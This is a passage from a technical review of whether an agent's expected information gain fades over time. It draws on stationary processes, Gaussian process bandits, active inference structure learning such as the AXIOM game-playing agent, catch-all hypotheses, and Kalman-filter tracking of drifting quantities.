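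2. Over long stretches, entropy per observation settles at some rate *S*₀, so *S*(*T*) = *S*₀*T* + *S*₁(*T*), where *S*₁(*T*)/*T* tends to zero.
3. The proportional parts cancel in step 1, which leaves only the *S*₁ terms.
4. As the future becomes unlimited, the remainder tends to *S*₁(*T*), which grows more slowly than *T*.

*How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) states the conditions as strict stationarity and a finite entropy rate. The coin-flipping agent can expect about 500,000 nats of surprise from a million flips, but only 6.5 of those nats are information about the coin's bias.

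The same argument applies to the information gain at a single step. A longer record never makes the next observation harder to predict on average, because the agent could ignore the oldest part of the record. The average surprise therefore never rises, and since it cannot fall forever, it settles at the level of the noise. The information gain is the average surprise minus the noise level, so it tends to zero.

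Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, test this kind of accounting on trained neural networks. They generate artificial documents, each on one of *D* hidden topics, where a topic is a set of frequencies for *K* words. With 512 topics and 32 words there are 15,872 numbers to learn. They prove that an ideal Bayesian learner's excess prediction error equals the expected information gain about those numbers. After *N* documents of *T* words each, the leading term per word is

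$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

For documents of 128 words, this is about 0.062 nats after 1,000 documents and 0.00062 after 100,000. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, approached their final error at the predicted rate, and the researchers tuned no constants to make the curves fit. The topic of each new document can still provide up to ln 512, or 6.2 nats, of information, however much the network has learned about the frequencies.

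### Learning an unknown function

The stationary argument describes a passive observer, but a curious agent chooses where to look and might find a way to keep its information gain high. Research on Gaussian processes addresses this possibility by bounding the information that the best possible choice of measurements can provide.

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, such as the temperature at every point of a building. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. The more strongly the kernel correlates nearby values, the smoother the function. The model has no fixed number of parameters because the function has a value at every point.

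Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, define the maximum information gain *γ_T* as the most that any *T* noisy measurements could reveal about the function. For a given set of points,

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\ln\det\left(\mathbf{1} + \frac{\mathbf{K}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where **K** is the table of correlations between the points, **1** is the identity matrix and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. If prior and noise both have variance 1, the first measurement at a point gives 0.35 nats and *T* measurements there give ½ ln(1 + *T*). Measuring somewhere else gives more, but nearby measurements overlap, so each addition is worth less the more the agent already has. Because of these diminishing returns, an agent that always measures the most uncertain point collects at least 63% of the maximum.

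How fast the maximum grows depends on the smoothness of the function and on the number of dimensions *d* of the space it covers. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, Srinivas and colleagues showed that *γ_T* grows no faster than (ln *T*) to the power *d* + 1. The Matérn kernels cover rougher functions and have an adjustable smoothness *ν*. For these, Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, proved a bound of

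$$T^{\,d/(2\nu+d)}$$

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. In two dimensions with *ν* = 1.5, the total grows like *T* to the power 0.4, where the bound of Srinivas and colleagues had allowed 0.67. The average gain per measurement then falls like *T* to the power −0.6. In ten dimensions with the same smoothness, the total grows like *T* to the power 0.77 and the average falls only like *T* to the power −0.23, because there is so much more function to explore.

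Lee and Javidi (2025), in *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization*, extend these bounds to other kernels and specify when they hold. Their Matérn version of the formula requires *ν* to be at least 1, or at least 1/2 when the number of dimensions is odd. For rougher functions, they have only a weaker bound. In two dimensions with *ν* = 0.75, for example, that bound grows faster than *T*, so it gives no useful limit.

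#### Why even a rough function runs low

A more general argument shows that the gain fades even where nobody has a good bound on the rate. It comes from Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, who adapted a theorem of Vakili and colleagues. They break the function into an infinite series of patterns, from the most important to the least, where each pattern has a size that measures how much it contributes to the function's variance. Let *δ_D* be the combined size of all the patterns after the first *D*. Then, for every *D*,

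$$\gamma_T \le \frac{D}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{T}{\sigma^2 D}\right) + \frac{\delta_D\,T}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the most an agent could learn about the first *D* patterns. It grows logarithmically, as it does for any model with *D* parameters. The second term covers all the other patterns and grows in proportion to *T*, but slowly if those patterns are small.

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the patterns after the first 99 have a combined size of 0.01. Dividing the bound by *T* shows that the long-run average gain cannot exceed 0.005 nats per measurement. If the patterns after the first 999 have a combined size of 0.001, the average cannot exceed 0.0005 nats. When the sizes have a finite sum, the combined size of the remaining patterns shrinks to zero as *D* grows, so the long-run average must be zero.

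The proof assumes that the function doesn't change over time and is defined on a bounded region, that the measurements have Gaussian noise, and that the kernel and the patterns have bounded values. Without noise, a single measurement of a real-valued quantity can give infinite information. Without a bounded region, an agent could keep moving to places where its earlier measurements don't help it predict the function, and gain 0.35 nats each time.

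### A test with endless rare species

The claim that gain fades faces a harder test when new kinds keep turning up. Suppose the island has infinitely many species, and the *j*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*j*². The most common species makes up 61% of the beetles, the next 15%, and the rest are progressively rarer. *On the variance of the number of occupied boxes* notes that with infinitely many fixed frequencies, the number of kinds seen grows without limit with probability one. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, collect formulas for this number and connect it with power laws.

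On this island, the naturalist can expect to have found about 138 species after 10,000 catches, when the chance that the next beetle belongs to a new species is about 1 in 145. After a million catches, the naturalist can expect about 1,380 species, and the chance falls to about 1 in 1,450. The naturalist never stops finding new species, but the gain per catch tends to zero because the remaining species are so rare that they hardly ever appear.

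Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the general pattern from a simple model in which a learner has mastered some situations and not others. If all situations are equally common, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one falls exponentially with time. If their frequencies follow a power law, the chance falls as a power of time, as the square root does on the island. He concludes that the shape of a learning curve reflects mainly the environment and only secondarily the learner. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) lists a second cause of power-law curves, which is that the patterns making up the target shrink according to a power law. This resembles the case of rough functions.

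Research on data compression gives upper limits on total information gain. Compressing messages from an unknown source takes extra code length, called redundancy. For a Bayesian, the average redundancy equals the total information gain about the source. The total gain under any prior over a class of sources therefore cannot exceed the lowest worst-case redundancy for that class.

Bontemps (2008), in *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets*, proved that this worst case grows like the square of ln *n* when the frequencies have an exponentially falling ceiling. If the ceiling falls by a factor of *e* from each kind to the next, the leading term is (ln *n*)²/4, or 48 nats after a million observations. This is close to the 49 nats for the Dirichlet process with *α* = 1, whose cluster frequencies also fall about that fast. The worst case is much larger for heavier tails. *Coding on countably infinite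 alphabets* (2008) considers a learner who knows that the frequencies lie under some power law but not which one. No method can guarantee that learner a total that grows more slowly than *n* to the power 0.9, 0.99 or any other power below 1.

In one extreme class of sources, the worst-case gain per observation does not shrink over time. *On redundancy of memoryless sources over countable alphabets* (2014) constructs this class from sources that nearly always produce the number 1. With probability *ε*, a source instead produces its secret number, which could be any of about 2 to the power 1/*ε* candidates. If *ε* is 1 in 1,000, the first appearance of the secret number gives 693 nats, which averages to 0.69 nats per observation up to that point. If *ε* is 1 in a million, the average is the same, but the secret number takes about a million observations to appear.

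Once the secret number of one of these sources has appeared, an agent can learn nothing more about it. The expected gain of an agent with a single fixed prior over *ε* also fades, because the prior can give only a little probability to extremely long waits. But for any period, however long, the class contains a source that would probably keep the agent learning at the full rate throughout.

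## Adding structure to a model during learning

A coherent nonparametric prior includes every later component from the start, but most active inference agents with growing models work differently. Some begin with a small model and add a state or a type of object when the existing ones explain an observation poorly. Others begin with a large model and remove the parts that the evidence does not support. Each added part has parameters the agent hasn't learned yet, so adding parts can restore information gain that had faded. How long this can continue depends on how often the agent adds parts and how much probability it gives them.

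### Comparing a model with a larger one

*Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) treats expanding the model as a yes-or-no choice the agent makes at each new observation. The agent compares its present model with one that has an extra part, mainly on their evidence, which is the probability each model gave to the observation.

In their simplest test, a program learns to recognise handwritten digits. It knows which digit each training image shows, but not how many styles of writing that digit there are. For each image, it compares the current model *m*, in which the best-fitting known style produced the image, with a larger model *m′*, in which a new style did. It then adds up three terms:

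$$(E - E') + (M - M') + \ln\frac{n}{N-n}$$

The sum is the log odds in favour of the smaller model, and the program keeps that model if the sum is positive. *E* and *E′* are the logarithms of the evidence for the smaller and larger models. *M* and *M′* are the mutual information between hidden states and observations under each model, which is high when different states produce clearly different images. The last term is a prior. In it, *n* is the number of styles found so far and *N* is the number the researchers assume exist, here 128. With one known style, this term favours a new one by 4.84 nats. It is neutral at 64 styles, counts against a new one by 4.84 nats at 127, and rules one out at 128.

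The researchers used 2,048 images of each digit. New styles appeared quickly at first and then more slowly. Most digits had about 50 common styles, plus others that appeared only once or twice. The digit 1 had about 16. The finished model classified 96% of new images correctly, compared with over 99% for the best deep learning systems. The researchers expect such a model to grow until no observation needs a new explanation.

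A second test in *Supervised structure learning* shows that adding structure to a model can give it more to explore, but only for a while. The program watched a carefully ordered presentation of three objects on a 9-by-9 grid. It added variables for vertical position, then horizontal position, then the object's identity. It now had the right structure but had seen only 19 of the 243 combinations of object and place. The researchers then let it move the objects itself, and the expected information gain from unfamiliar combinations dominated its choices. It visited every location within 128 trials. The novelty of the combinations continued to fall, and after about 512 trials the program preferred to stay in the rewarded location.

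### Pruning a model afterwards

Bayesian model reduction works in the opposite direction. The agent first learns with a flexible model and then asks whether a simpler one would have explained the same data better. It does not have to go back to the data, because its counts contain everything it needs. Let *a* be the counts it started with, *b* the counts after learning and *a′* the starting counts of the simpler model. Then

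$$\ln\frac{P(o\mid a')}{P(o\mid a)} = \ln B(b+a'-a) - \ln B(a') - \ln B(b) + \ln B(a)$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard function of the counts.

Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for "correct" and 1 for "incorrect", and an action then turns out to be correct five times in a row. The flexible model, which allows any frequency, assigns this record a probability of 1/6. A simpler model in which the action is always correct assigns it a probability of 1, a lead of ln 6, or 1.79 nats. A single incorrect result would eliminate the simpler model. Researchers can prevent this by giving "incorrect" a small starting count in that model, such as 1/32, instead of zero.

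In the digit model, reduction removed 65,448 of about 2.3 million parameters. The log evidence rose by 5.53 nats per pixel, but accuracy barely changed, from 96.12% to 96.14%.

### Choosing experiments that separate the rules

In the three-ball task, Friston and colleagues use reduction to guide what the agent does as well as what it believes. If the centre ball is red, the correct answer is the colour of the left ball; if it is blue, the colour of the right ball; and if it is green, the answer is green. Like this rule, each of the 81 candidates makes one of the three balls a pointer, and each of the pointer's three possible colours selects the ball whose colour is the answer, which gives 3 × 3³ rules. If a rule could select a ball separately for each of the 27 possible colour arrangements, there would be 3²⁷ rules, or about 7.6 trillion.

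The agent keeps a single set of counts, which starts as the average of all 81 rules. To value an action, it goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the outcome and adds the corresponding counts to its own.
2. It uses model reduction to work out the probability of every rule, with and without the added counts.
3. It takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities as the expected information gain about models.

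The agent adds this to its expected gains about states and parameters. While it is still comparing rules, it looks only one step ahead. It commits to a rule once the log odds of that rule against all the others combined pass 16 nats. This threshold measures confidence, whereas the agent can gain at most 4.39 nats of information about which rule is true.

In the run where the agent committed at trial 18, it had made a choice on almost every move until then, because right and wrong answers were both informative. Afterwards it made no wrong choices. Over 64 games, the agent most often needed about 14 trials to find the rule, though it occasionally needed only nine and sometimes more than 40. The researchers then repeated the games with parts of the information gain removed. The score is the number of correct answers minus incorrect ones.

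| Information gain that the agent values | Average time to find the rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| States, parameters and models | 19.4 trials | 150 |
| States only | 28.5 trials | 89.2 |
| None | Not found within 64 trials in about half the games | 51 |

The fall from 28.5 to 19.4 trials combines the effects of valuing information about parameters and about models. The only evidence on the second effect alone comes from a single sequence of trials, in which an agent that didn't value information about models was still undecided between two rules after 32 trials. Friston and colleagues conclude that information gain about parameters is enough to eliminate many implausible rules, and that information gain about models matters most near the end, when a few good candidates remain.

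In one of the 64 games, the agent committed to a wrong rule at trial six. The researchers describe this as jumping to conclusions, and say that even a strict threshold cannot rule it out. But an exact Bayesian agent with the same 81 rules would become that confident in a wrong rule in fewer than one game in 100,000. One failure in 64 therefore suggests that the agent's approximate scores made it overconfident. This matters for any argument that relies on the entropy bound, because the bound assumes exact updating.

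Multiplying the agent's counts by 512 after it commits, to suppress novelty, would also make mistakes hard to undo. An agent with a count of 512 for a wrong prediction would need about 512 contrary results before it considered the two outcomes equally likely.

### When growth creates new uncertainty

The three-ball agent has a fixed list of rules, so the entropy bound covers everything it can learn about them. The bound also applies to a growing model if its growth follows a prior the agent has from the start, such as the digit program's prior over 128 styles.

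The accounting changes if the agent invents hypotheses as it needs them. Suppose an agent has settled on one hypothesis and has almost no uncertainty left. It then thinks of a rival and gives it probability *q*. Its entropy jumps to

$$h(q) = q\ln\frac{1}{q} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1}{1-q}$$

For *q* = 1/2 this is 0.69 nats, and the agent can now hope to gain all of it. No observation caused the jump, and the agent's original prior did not allow for it. If the agent invents an equally plausible rival every 100 steps, and settles which of the two is right before inventing the next, it gains an average of 0.0069 nats per step forever in a world that never changes.

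If the agent instead becomes more sceptical of its own inventions, giving the first rival a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, the jumps add up to at most 2.19 nats, however many rivals it invents. Whether the total is bounded therefore depends on how the agent assigns probabilities to new rivals.

New components also bring new parameters. If a component has two possible outcomes and the agent starts with a count of 1 for each, it expects to gain 0.193 nats from the first visit, as with the coin, and about 0.85 nats from the first ten. *Supervised structure learning* uses smaller starting counts of 1/16. With two outcomes, the expected gain from the first visit is then 0.60 nats, because the agent expects one outcome to be nearly certain and a single observation should reveal which. The expected gain from the second visit is only 0.12 nats.

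To see how fast a model must grow to keep this up, suppose that *C* two-outcome components share *t* visits equally. The total gain is roughly

$$\frac{C}{2}\ln\frac{t}{C}$$

If the number of components grows like the square root of time, an agent has 1,000 of them after a million steps and an average gain of about 0.0035 nats per step. After 100 million steps, it has 10,000 components and the average has fallen to 0.0005. The average stays above some fixed positive level only if the number of components grows in proportion to time.

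### A growing agent in ten video games

Heins and colleagues (2025) tested AXIOM, an active inference agent that expands its model while it learns to play simple video games from the pixels on the screen. AXIOM has separate sets of components for the objects it sees, their types, the ways they move, and the situations that determine what happens next, such as a ball close to a paddle.

Each set grows by the same rule. When a new observation *y* arrives, AXIOM finds the existing component that explains it best. It creates a new component if

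$$\max_c \ell_c < \ln p_0(y) + \ln\alpha$$

Here *ℓ_c* is the expected log probability of the observation under component *c*, and *p*₀ is its probability under an empty component that has seen no data. A small *α* makes it harder to add a component. With *α* = 0.1, an empty component has to explain the observation ten times better than the best existing one.

Heins and colleagues describe this rule as a deterministic version of the Chinese restaurant process, but their formula omits the weight that a component gains in that process with every observation assigned to it. Suppose an existing component predicts a number with a standard deviation of 1, while an empty component has the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. With *α* = 0.1, noise alone would trigger a new component about once in 440 observations. If the rule also multiplied the existing component's probability by its 1,000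 past observations, that would happen about once in 700,000. These false components would soon cover the outlying values, so this kind of noise would not produce steady growth. But the agent does not become less ready to add components with experience, as it would under a Chinese restaurant process.

Two other features limit growth. AXIOM has preset limits of 32 objects, 32 types, 500 ways of moving and 5,000 situations. Every 500 frames, it also looks for pairs of situations to merge. It simulates data from its own model and accepts a merger if the merged model predicts the next reward and movement at least as well as the current one.

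#### Pruning and novelty

Merging components reduces novelty because the new component inherits the combined counts of the old ones. With two possible outcomes, if ten components with a total count of 5 each become one with a count of 50, the expected information gain from another visit falls from about 0.1 nats to 0.01. The agent now treats the ten situations as a single familiar one, although it has made no new observations.

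Merging lowered the agent's score in Cross, a game where the player has to get across a busy road. It combined the player's positions into a few familiar components, so the agent found collisions with cars more informative than the far side. Its average score over 10,000 steps was −68. Without merging, each position kept its own component, the rarely visited top of the screen still attracted the agent, and the score was −34. An agent that placed no value on information scored −7 because it gave up trying to cross after a few collisions.

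In most of the ten games, information gain lowered the total score because the agent repeated harmful collisions to learn about them. Merging was essential in other games, such as Gold, where the player moves freely to collect coins. The average score in Gold was 190 with merging and 45 without, because merging let the agent apply what it learned in one place elsewhere.

#### Does the growth continue?

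In Explode, a game about catching falling bombs, the number of situation components fell sharply as AXIOM merged them. Information gain per step also declined, and it drove the agent's play for only the first few hundred steps. The agent could keep adding components, but this did not keep it curious.

A likely explanation for this decline is that a few components were enough to explain a simple game, and merging removed most of the rest. The caps did not cause it. If AXIOM had filled all 5,000 situation components and visited them equally often, with two outcomes each, its expected gain would have taken about 500,000 steps to fall to 0.005 nats, but the games lasted only 10,000 steps.

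Adding a component to a model does not always give the agent more to learn. AXIOM fixes the parameters of each new way of moving when it adds one, and it counts only information about situations when planning. A new way of moving therefore adds to the agent's curiosity only if it changes what the agent can learn about situations.

A model can start growing again when its environment changes. Halfway through some runs, the researchers changed the colours of all the objects. In Explode, AXIOM created new types for the recoloured player and bomb, and mistook the recoloured bomber for the old player. It had to relearn how the new types behave, and its score dipped before recovering. When the researchers made it identify objects by shape alone, it recognised all three. The rules of the game had not changed, so an agent can have new things to learn simply because its model sorts objects by the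 wrong features.

These experiments cover short runs in small worlds, and they leave open two ways in which growth could last. First, the model's components may be too simple for the world. An agent that approximates a curve with straight segments can always improve the fit by adding more, and with more data, smaller improvements can justify another segment. But if the curve stays the same, the number of segments should grow more slowly than the data, as with the histogram bins of Bialek and colleagues, so the gain would still fade. Second, the agent could repeatedly merge two components, find that the merged one predicts badly, and split it again, possibly relearning the same facts each time. Heins and colleagues do not report such a cycle.

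### Hypotheses nobody has thought of yet

Friston and colleagues call the choice of candidate models an outstanding issue. They generate their 81 rules with a recipe that looks for variables with matching values, such as the colour of a ball and the colour of an answer. They note that other recipes are possible. For example, a correct answer might count only while the agent is looking at the starting position, or one pointer might determine which ball acts as the next pointer. If the true rule is of this kind, the agent cannot discover it by gaining information about the 81 candidates.

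Philosophers of science have long discussed this problem, because scientists also test theories before anyone has thought of the best one. In 1970 Abner Shimony proposed that a scientist reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that none of the theories considered so far is true. The scientist can then give some of that probability to a new theory.

If a growing agent starts with 10% of its probability on the catch-all, all the hypotheses it later invents can together take at most that 10% before any evidence comes in. But this limit does not guarantee a finite total information gain, because an infinite list of hypotheses can share 10% of the probability and still have infinite entropy if the shares shrink too slowly.

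*New theory about old evidence* (2016), by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, develops the catch-all into open-minded Bayesianism. Nobody knows what an unformulated theory would predict, so they represent the catch-all by a set of probability assignments. When a new theory appears, the scientist splits it off from the catch-all and keeps the ratios between the old theories' probabilities the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø reached a similar rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, in a 2013 theory of how people's beliefs change as they become aware of new possibilities.

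Suppose an agent gives three rules probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and then thinks of a fourth, to which it gives 10%. Keeping the ratios changes the first three to 45%, 27% and 18%. If *U* is the entropy before the change and *q* is the newcomer's share, the entropy afterwards is

$$h(q) + (1-q)\,U$$

In this example it rises from 1.03 to 1.25 nats. The ratio rule determines what happens to the old hypotheses but not the value of *q*, so an agent can follow the rule and still give every new hypothesis a probability of 1/2, which leads to unlimited gain.

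*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers a way to set *q*. It starts from the class of all computable hypotheses, so in theory no hypothesis is ever new. When someone thinks of a hypothesis *H*, it receives the weight it would have had from the start, 2^(−*K*(*H*)), where *K*(*H*) is the length in bits of its shortest description. All the old evidence then counts for or against it. This also guards against hypotheses made to fit the data. A hypothesis that lists 1,000 random coin flips needs a description about 1,000 bits long, so its weight is negligible.

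With exactly these weights, the prior has infinite entropy. Inq, the agent that considers every computable environment, has a small extra term *ε* in its prior that makes the entropy finite. An agent that assigned Inq's weights to the hypotheses it invented could gain only a bounded total amount of information about which hypothesis is true, even if it kept inventing new ones forever. However, no program can calculate *K* in general, so a real agent would have to estimate Inq's weights.

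*On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* rejects the idea of a complete list of theories. It argues that the class of all conceivable theories is undefined, so a theory's probability within that class is undefined too. Restricting the class to computable hypotheses answers this objection by making the list definite, but it assumes that the truth is on the list. Without that assumption, we have no prior from which to derive a limit on total information gain.

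Expected information gain depends on what each hypothesis predicts, and the catch-all makes no definite predictions. A curious agent can therefore be unsure whether its list is complete and still be unable to calculate how much an experiment would teach it about that. In the three-ball task, the agent's information gain about models covers only the 81 rules. Its information gain about parameters also rewards it for trying unfamiliar combinations of colours, gaze and choice, so it may collect evidence that the answer depends on where it is looking. But it could not commit to such a rule, because it chooses only from its list. AXIOM can add to its list, but it creates a component only after an observation that its existing components explain badly. Curiosity about the existing parts of their models may lead both agents to such observations, but neither agent's formula includes a reward for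 discovering a missing hypothesis.

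## Tracking a world that drifts

An agent can stay curious without its model growing, as long as the world keeps changing. In Friston and colleagues' three-ball task, even an agent that already knows the rule has to look at the new colours on every trial. It needs to see the centre ball and, two times out of three, one other ball, which gives it an average of 1.83 of the 3.30 nats available per trial.

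This is consistent with the entropy bound, because the target is a list of colours that gets longer with every trial.

The new colours have nothing to do with the old ones, but most things that change, such as the temperature of a room, stay close to their recent values. What an agent learned a moment ago is then still partly valid, and the information gain depends on how fast that knowledge goes out of date.

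### Measuring a drifting quantity

Suppose an agent measures a room's temperature once per step. Between measurements the temperature changes by a random amount with variance *q*, and each measurement has a random error with variance *r*. The agent knows both variances. The exact Bayesian method for this problem is the Kalman filter, which represents the agent's belief as a best estimate and a variance. The belief's variance changes in two stages at each step.

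1. The drift adds *q* to the variance. Call the result *P*.
2. The measurement reduces the variance from *P* to *Pr*/(*P* + *r*), which gives the agent ½ ln(1 + *P*/*r*) nats.

After a while, the drift adds exactly as much variance as the measurement removes. Then *P* = *Pr*/(*P* + *r*) + *q*, which simplifies to *P*² = *qP* + *qr* and has the solution

$$P = \frac{q+\sqrt{q^2+4qr}}{2}$$

If *q* is 0.01 and *r* is 1, the typical drift per step is a tenth of the typical measurement error. The variance rises to 0.105 before each measurement and falls to 0.095 after it, so each measurement gives 0.050 nats of information. The table compares this case with a fixed temperature. Both start from a variance of 1.

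| Measurement | Gain, fixed (nats) | Gain, drifting (nats) | Total, fixed (nats) | Total, drifting (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10th | 0.048 | 0.064 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 100th | 0.005 | 0.050 | 2.31 | 5.85 |
| 1,000th | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 3.45 | 50.8 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.0000005 | 0.050 | 6.91 | about 50,000 |

The drifting temperature is a case of persistent gain. Its millionth measurement yields about 0.05 nats, roughly as much as the tenth measurement of a fixed temperature. Whether that is enough to influence an agent depends on the agent's preferences.

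When the drift is small compared with the noise, the gain is close to ½√(*q*/*r*). Because of the square root, even very slow drift matters. If *q* is a hundred times smaller, the gain is only ten times smaller, at 0.005 nats. The gain stays at that level, whereas the gain from flipping a coin reaches it after 100 flips and keeps falling.

More noise reduces the information gained from each measurement, while more drift increases it, although both make the agent less certain of the temperature. If *r* rises from 1 to 100, the variance after each measurement rises from 0.095 to 0.995, but the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.005 nats, so the agent has less reason to measure.

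### When curiosity has nothing to choose between

In this example the gain depends only on the variances, not on the temperature. If the agent could heat or cool the room, it would expect the same 0.05 nats whatever it did. The information term would be equal for all its plans and would not affect its choice, so a persistent gain does not guarantee exploration.

Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved that in models with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and actions that simply add to the state, every action gives the same expected information gain, over any number of steps. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) builds on this proof and shows that curiosity can matter again if the observation noise depends on the state. Suppose an agent can leave a quantity at 0 or move it to 2, with a variance of 2 before the measurement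 in either case. If the noise variance is always 1, both actions give 0.55 nats. If the noise variance is 1 plus the square of the quantity's expected value, staying still gives 0.55 nats but moving gives only 0.17, so curiosity favors staying where the sensor is less noisy.

### Curiosity returns to neglected places

When several things drift and an agent can look at only one at a time, it must also choose which to look at. In a restless bandit, an agent chooses repeatedly among options that change whether or not they are chosen. The variance of each neglected option rises by *q* per step. If an agent has watched the drifting temperature for a long time and then looks away, its next measurement gives 0.09 nats after 10 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 1.20 after 1,000.

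*When are Kalman-filter restless bandits indexable?* (2015) considers an agent that tracks several random walks in this way. If the agent takes turns among 10 of our drifting temperatures, it gains 0.16 nats per step indefinitely. With 100, it gains 0.48. A larger drifting world therefore raises the long-run gain per step, whereas a larger fixed world only delays the decline.

If each look carries a penalty, the agent should wait until its uncertainty is high enough. Dance and Silander (2017), in *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems*, proved that the best policy for observing a random walk is to look whenever the variance passes a threshold. Their agent minimises its variance plus the penalty for looking. Since a look gives more information when the variance is higher, this rule is equivalent to a threshold on information gain. With a threshold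 of 0.25 nats, an agent would check our drifting temperature about every 26 steps for as long as it ran. It would measure a fixed temperature just once, because a second measurement would give only 0.20 nats.

*Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) examines how much expected reward an agent should give up to try an uncertain option in a restless bandit with rewards. Piray proves that, for a single option weighed against a fixed income, this amount never falls when the drift gets faster and never rises when the noise increases. He also simulated agents choosing among four options over 200 steps. The table shows how much reward they lost compared with always knowing the best option.

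| Agent | Options differ mainly in noise | Options differ mainly in drift |
|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 84.5 | 323.3 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.8 | 141.8 |
| Piray's method | 74.0 | 103.3 |

Thompson sampling explores more when it is more uncertain, whatever the cause. It cut the loss by more than half when drift caused most of the differences, but was worse than not exploring at all when noise caused them.

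#### Functions that drift

The unknown functions that Gaussian processes describe can drift too. Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study an agent that searches for the highest point of a function while the function changes. At each step the new function is

$$f_{t+1} = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,f_t + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,g_{t+1}$$

where *g* is a fresh random function and *ε* sets the speed of change. For smooth functions, they prove that any agent's total shortfall from the highest point grows at least in proportion to *ε* times the number of steps. This would be true even if the agent could see the whole function after each step, because the highest point would already have moved. They compared a method that discards its data at regular intervals with one that gradually gives old data less weight, and found that gradual forgetting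 worked better.

Most analyses of these methods make the agent value uncertainty more over time, to keep it from becoming overconfident. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026) prove in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* that a constant weight on uncertainty is enough when the function drifts, because the drift keeps renewing the agent's uncertainty. They also prove an upper bound on the information that the best choice of measurements can provide. For very smooth functions, the average per step is at most on the order of √*ε*, up to logarithmic factors. An agent can come close to this just by measuring the same point repeatedly. If the noise and the function both have variance 1, that gives about ½√*ε* nats per step, or 0.05 when *ε* is 0.01.

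### Tracking without accumulating

After a million measurements of the drifting temperature, the agent has gained about 50,000 nats, but it knows the current temperature no better than it did after 50 measurements. The variance of its estimate is 0.095, which is what it would be after about ten measurements of a fixed temperature. Each new measurement gets about 9.5% of the weight in the estimate and reduces the weight of all the earlier ones, so half the total weight is on the last seven measurements.

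By the chain rule, the 50,000 nats are information about the temperature's entire path, including all its past values. An agent that only wants to know the present temperature has no use for most of this information, so it tracks the temperature without accumulating knowledge about it.

An agent can accumulate knowledge in a changing world if the changes follow a rule. Sun (2026), in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, simulated a maze of rings with gates that open and close between visits. The state of the gates on one ring matched the state on the next 90% of the time. An agent that learned this relation improved its predictions from 56% correct to 90% over 64 visits, which is about the best possible. It did equally well on a pair of rings it had not seen in training. When the match was random, its predictions stayed at chance regardless of the number of visits.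 In both cases, though, the agent could still learn the new state of the gates on every visit.

The relation between the rings is fixed, so the agent gains less and less information about it, as it would about a coin's bias, but it keeps gaining information about the current state of the gates.

### How much of the gain concerns the future

To separate what is useful now from what will be useful later, consider a quantity that drifts but tends to return to its average. Let *φ* be the correlation between its values at successive steps. If *φ* is near 1 the quantity changes slowly, and if *φ* is 0 each value is unrelated to the last. Suppose that the quantity and the measurement noise both have a variance of 1. The variance before each measurement then settles at

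$$P = \sqrt{1-\varphi^2}$$

and the gain about the current value is ½ ln(1 + *P*), as before.

A measurement's information gain about the future is how much it improves the agent's predictions of all later measurements, beyond what the earlier ones already allowed. Because mutual information is symmetric, this gain is also how much the later measurements would help to predict this one.

1. Given only the past, the next measurement has a variance of *P* + 1, where the 1 is noise.
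2. The process looks the same in reverse, so the future alone would also leave a variance of *P* about the current value. The past and future together leave *P*/(2 − *P*).
3. The gain is half the logarithm of the ratio between *P* + 1 and *P*/(2 − *P*) + 1, which simplifies to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{P(1-P)}{2}\right)$$

This is zero when *P* is 0 and when *P* is 1. If the world changes very slowly, the agent already knows nearly everything a measurement could reveal, while if it changes completely at every step, a measurement reveals a lot about the present but is useless by the next step.

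| Correlation between steps | Gain about the current value (nats) | Gain about the future (nats) | Information held about the future (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.066 | 0.029 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.181 | 0.058 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.028 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.345 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.347 | 0 | 0 |

The gain about the future peaks at 0.059 nats when the correlation is about 0.87. The last column shows the predictive information, which stays constant however long the agent runs. With a correlation of 0.99, an agent gains roughly 66,000 nats about successive values over a million steps, but at any time its whole record contains only 0.70 nats about what comes next.

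### Giving priority to information that lasts

An agent that ignores the difference between these two kinds of gain can lose a lot of reward. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example with two coins. At each step an agent tosses one of them and wins a dollar if it lands heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but at each step there is a 99% chance that someone replaces it with a new coin, which is again equally likely to be either type.

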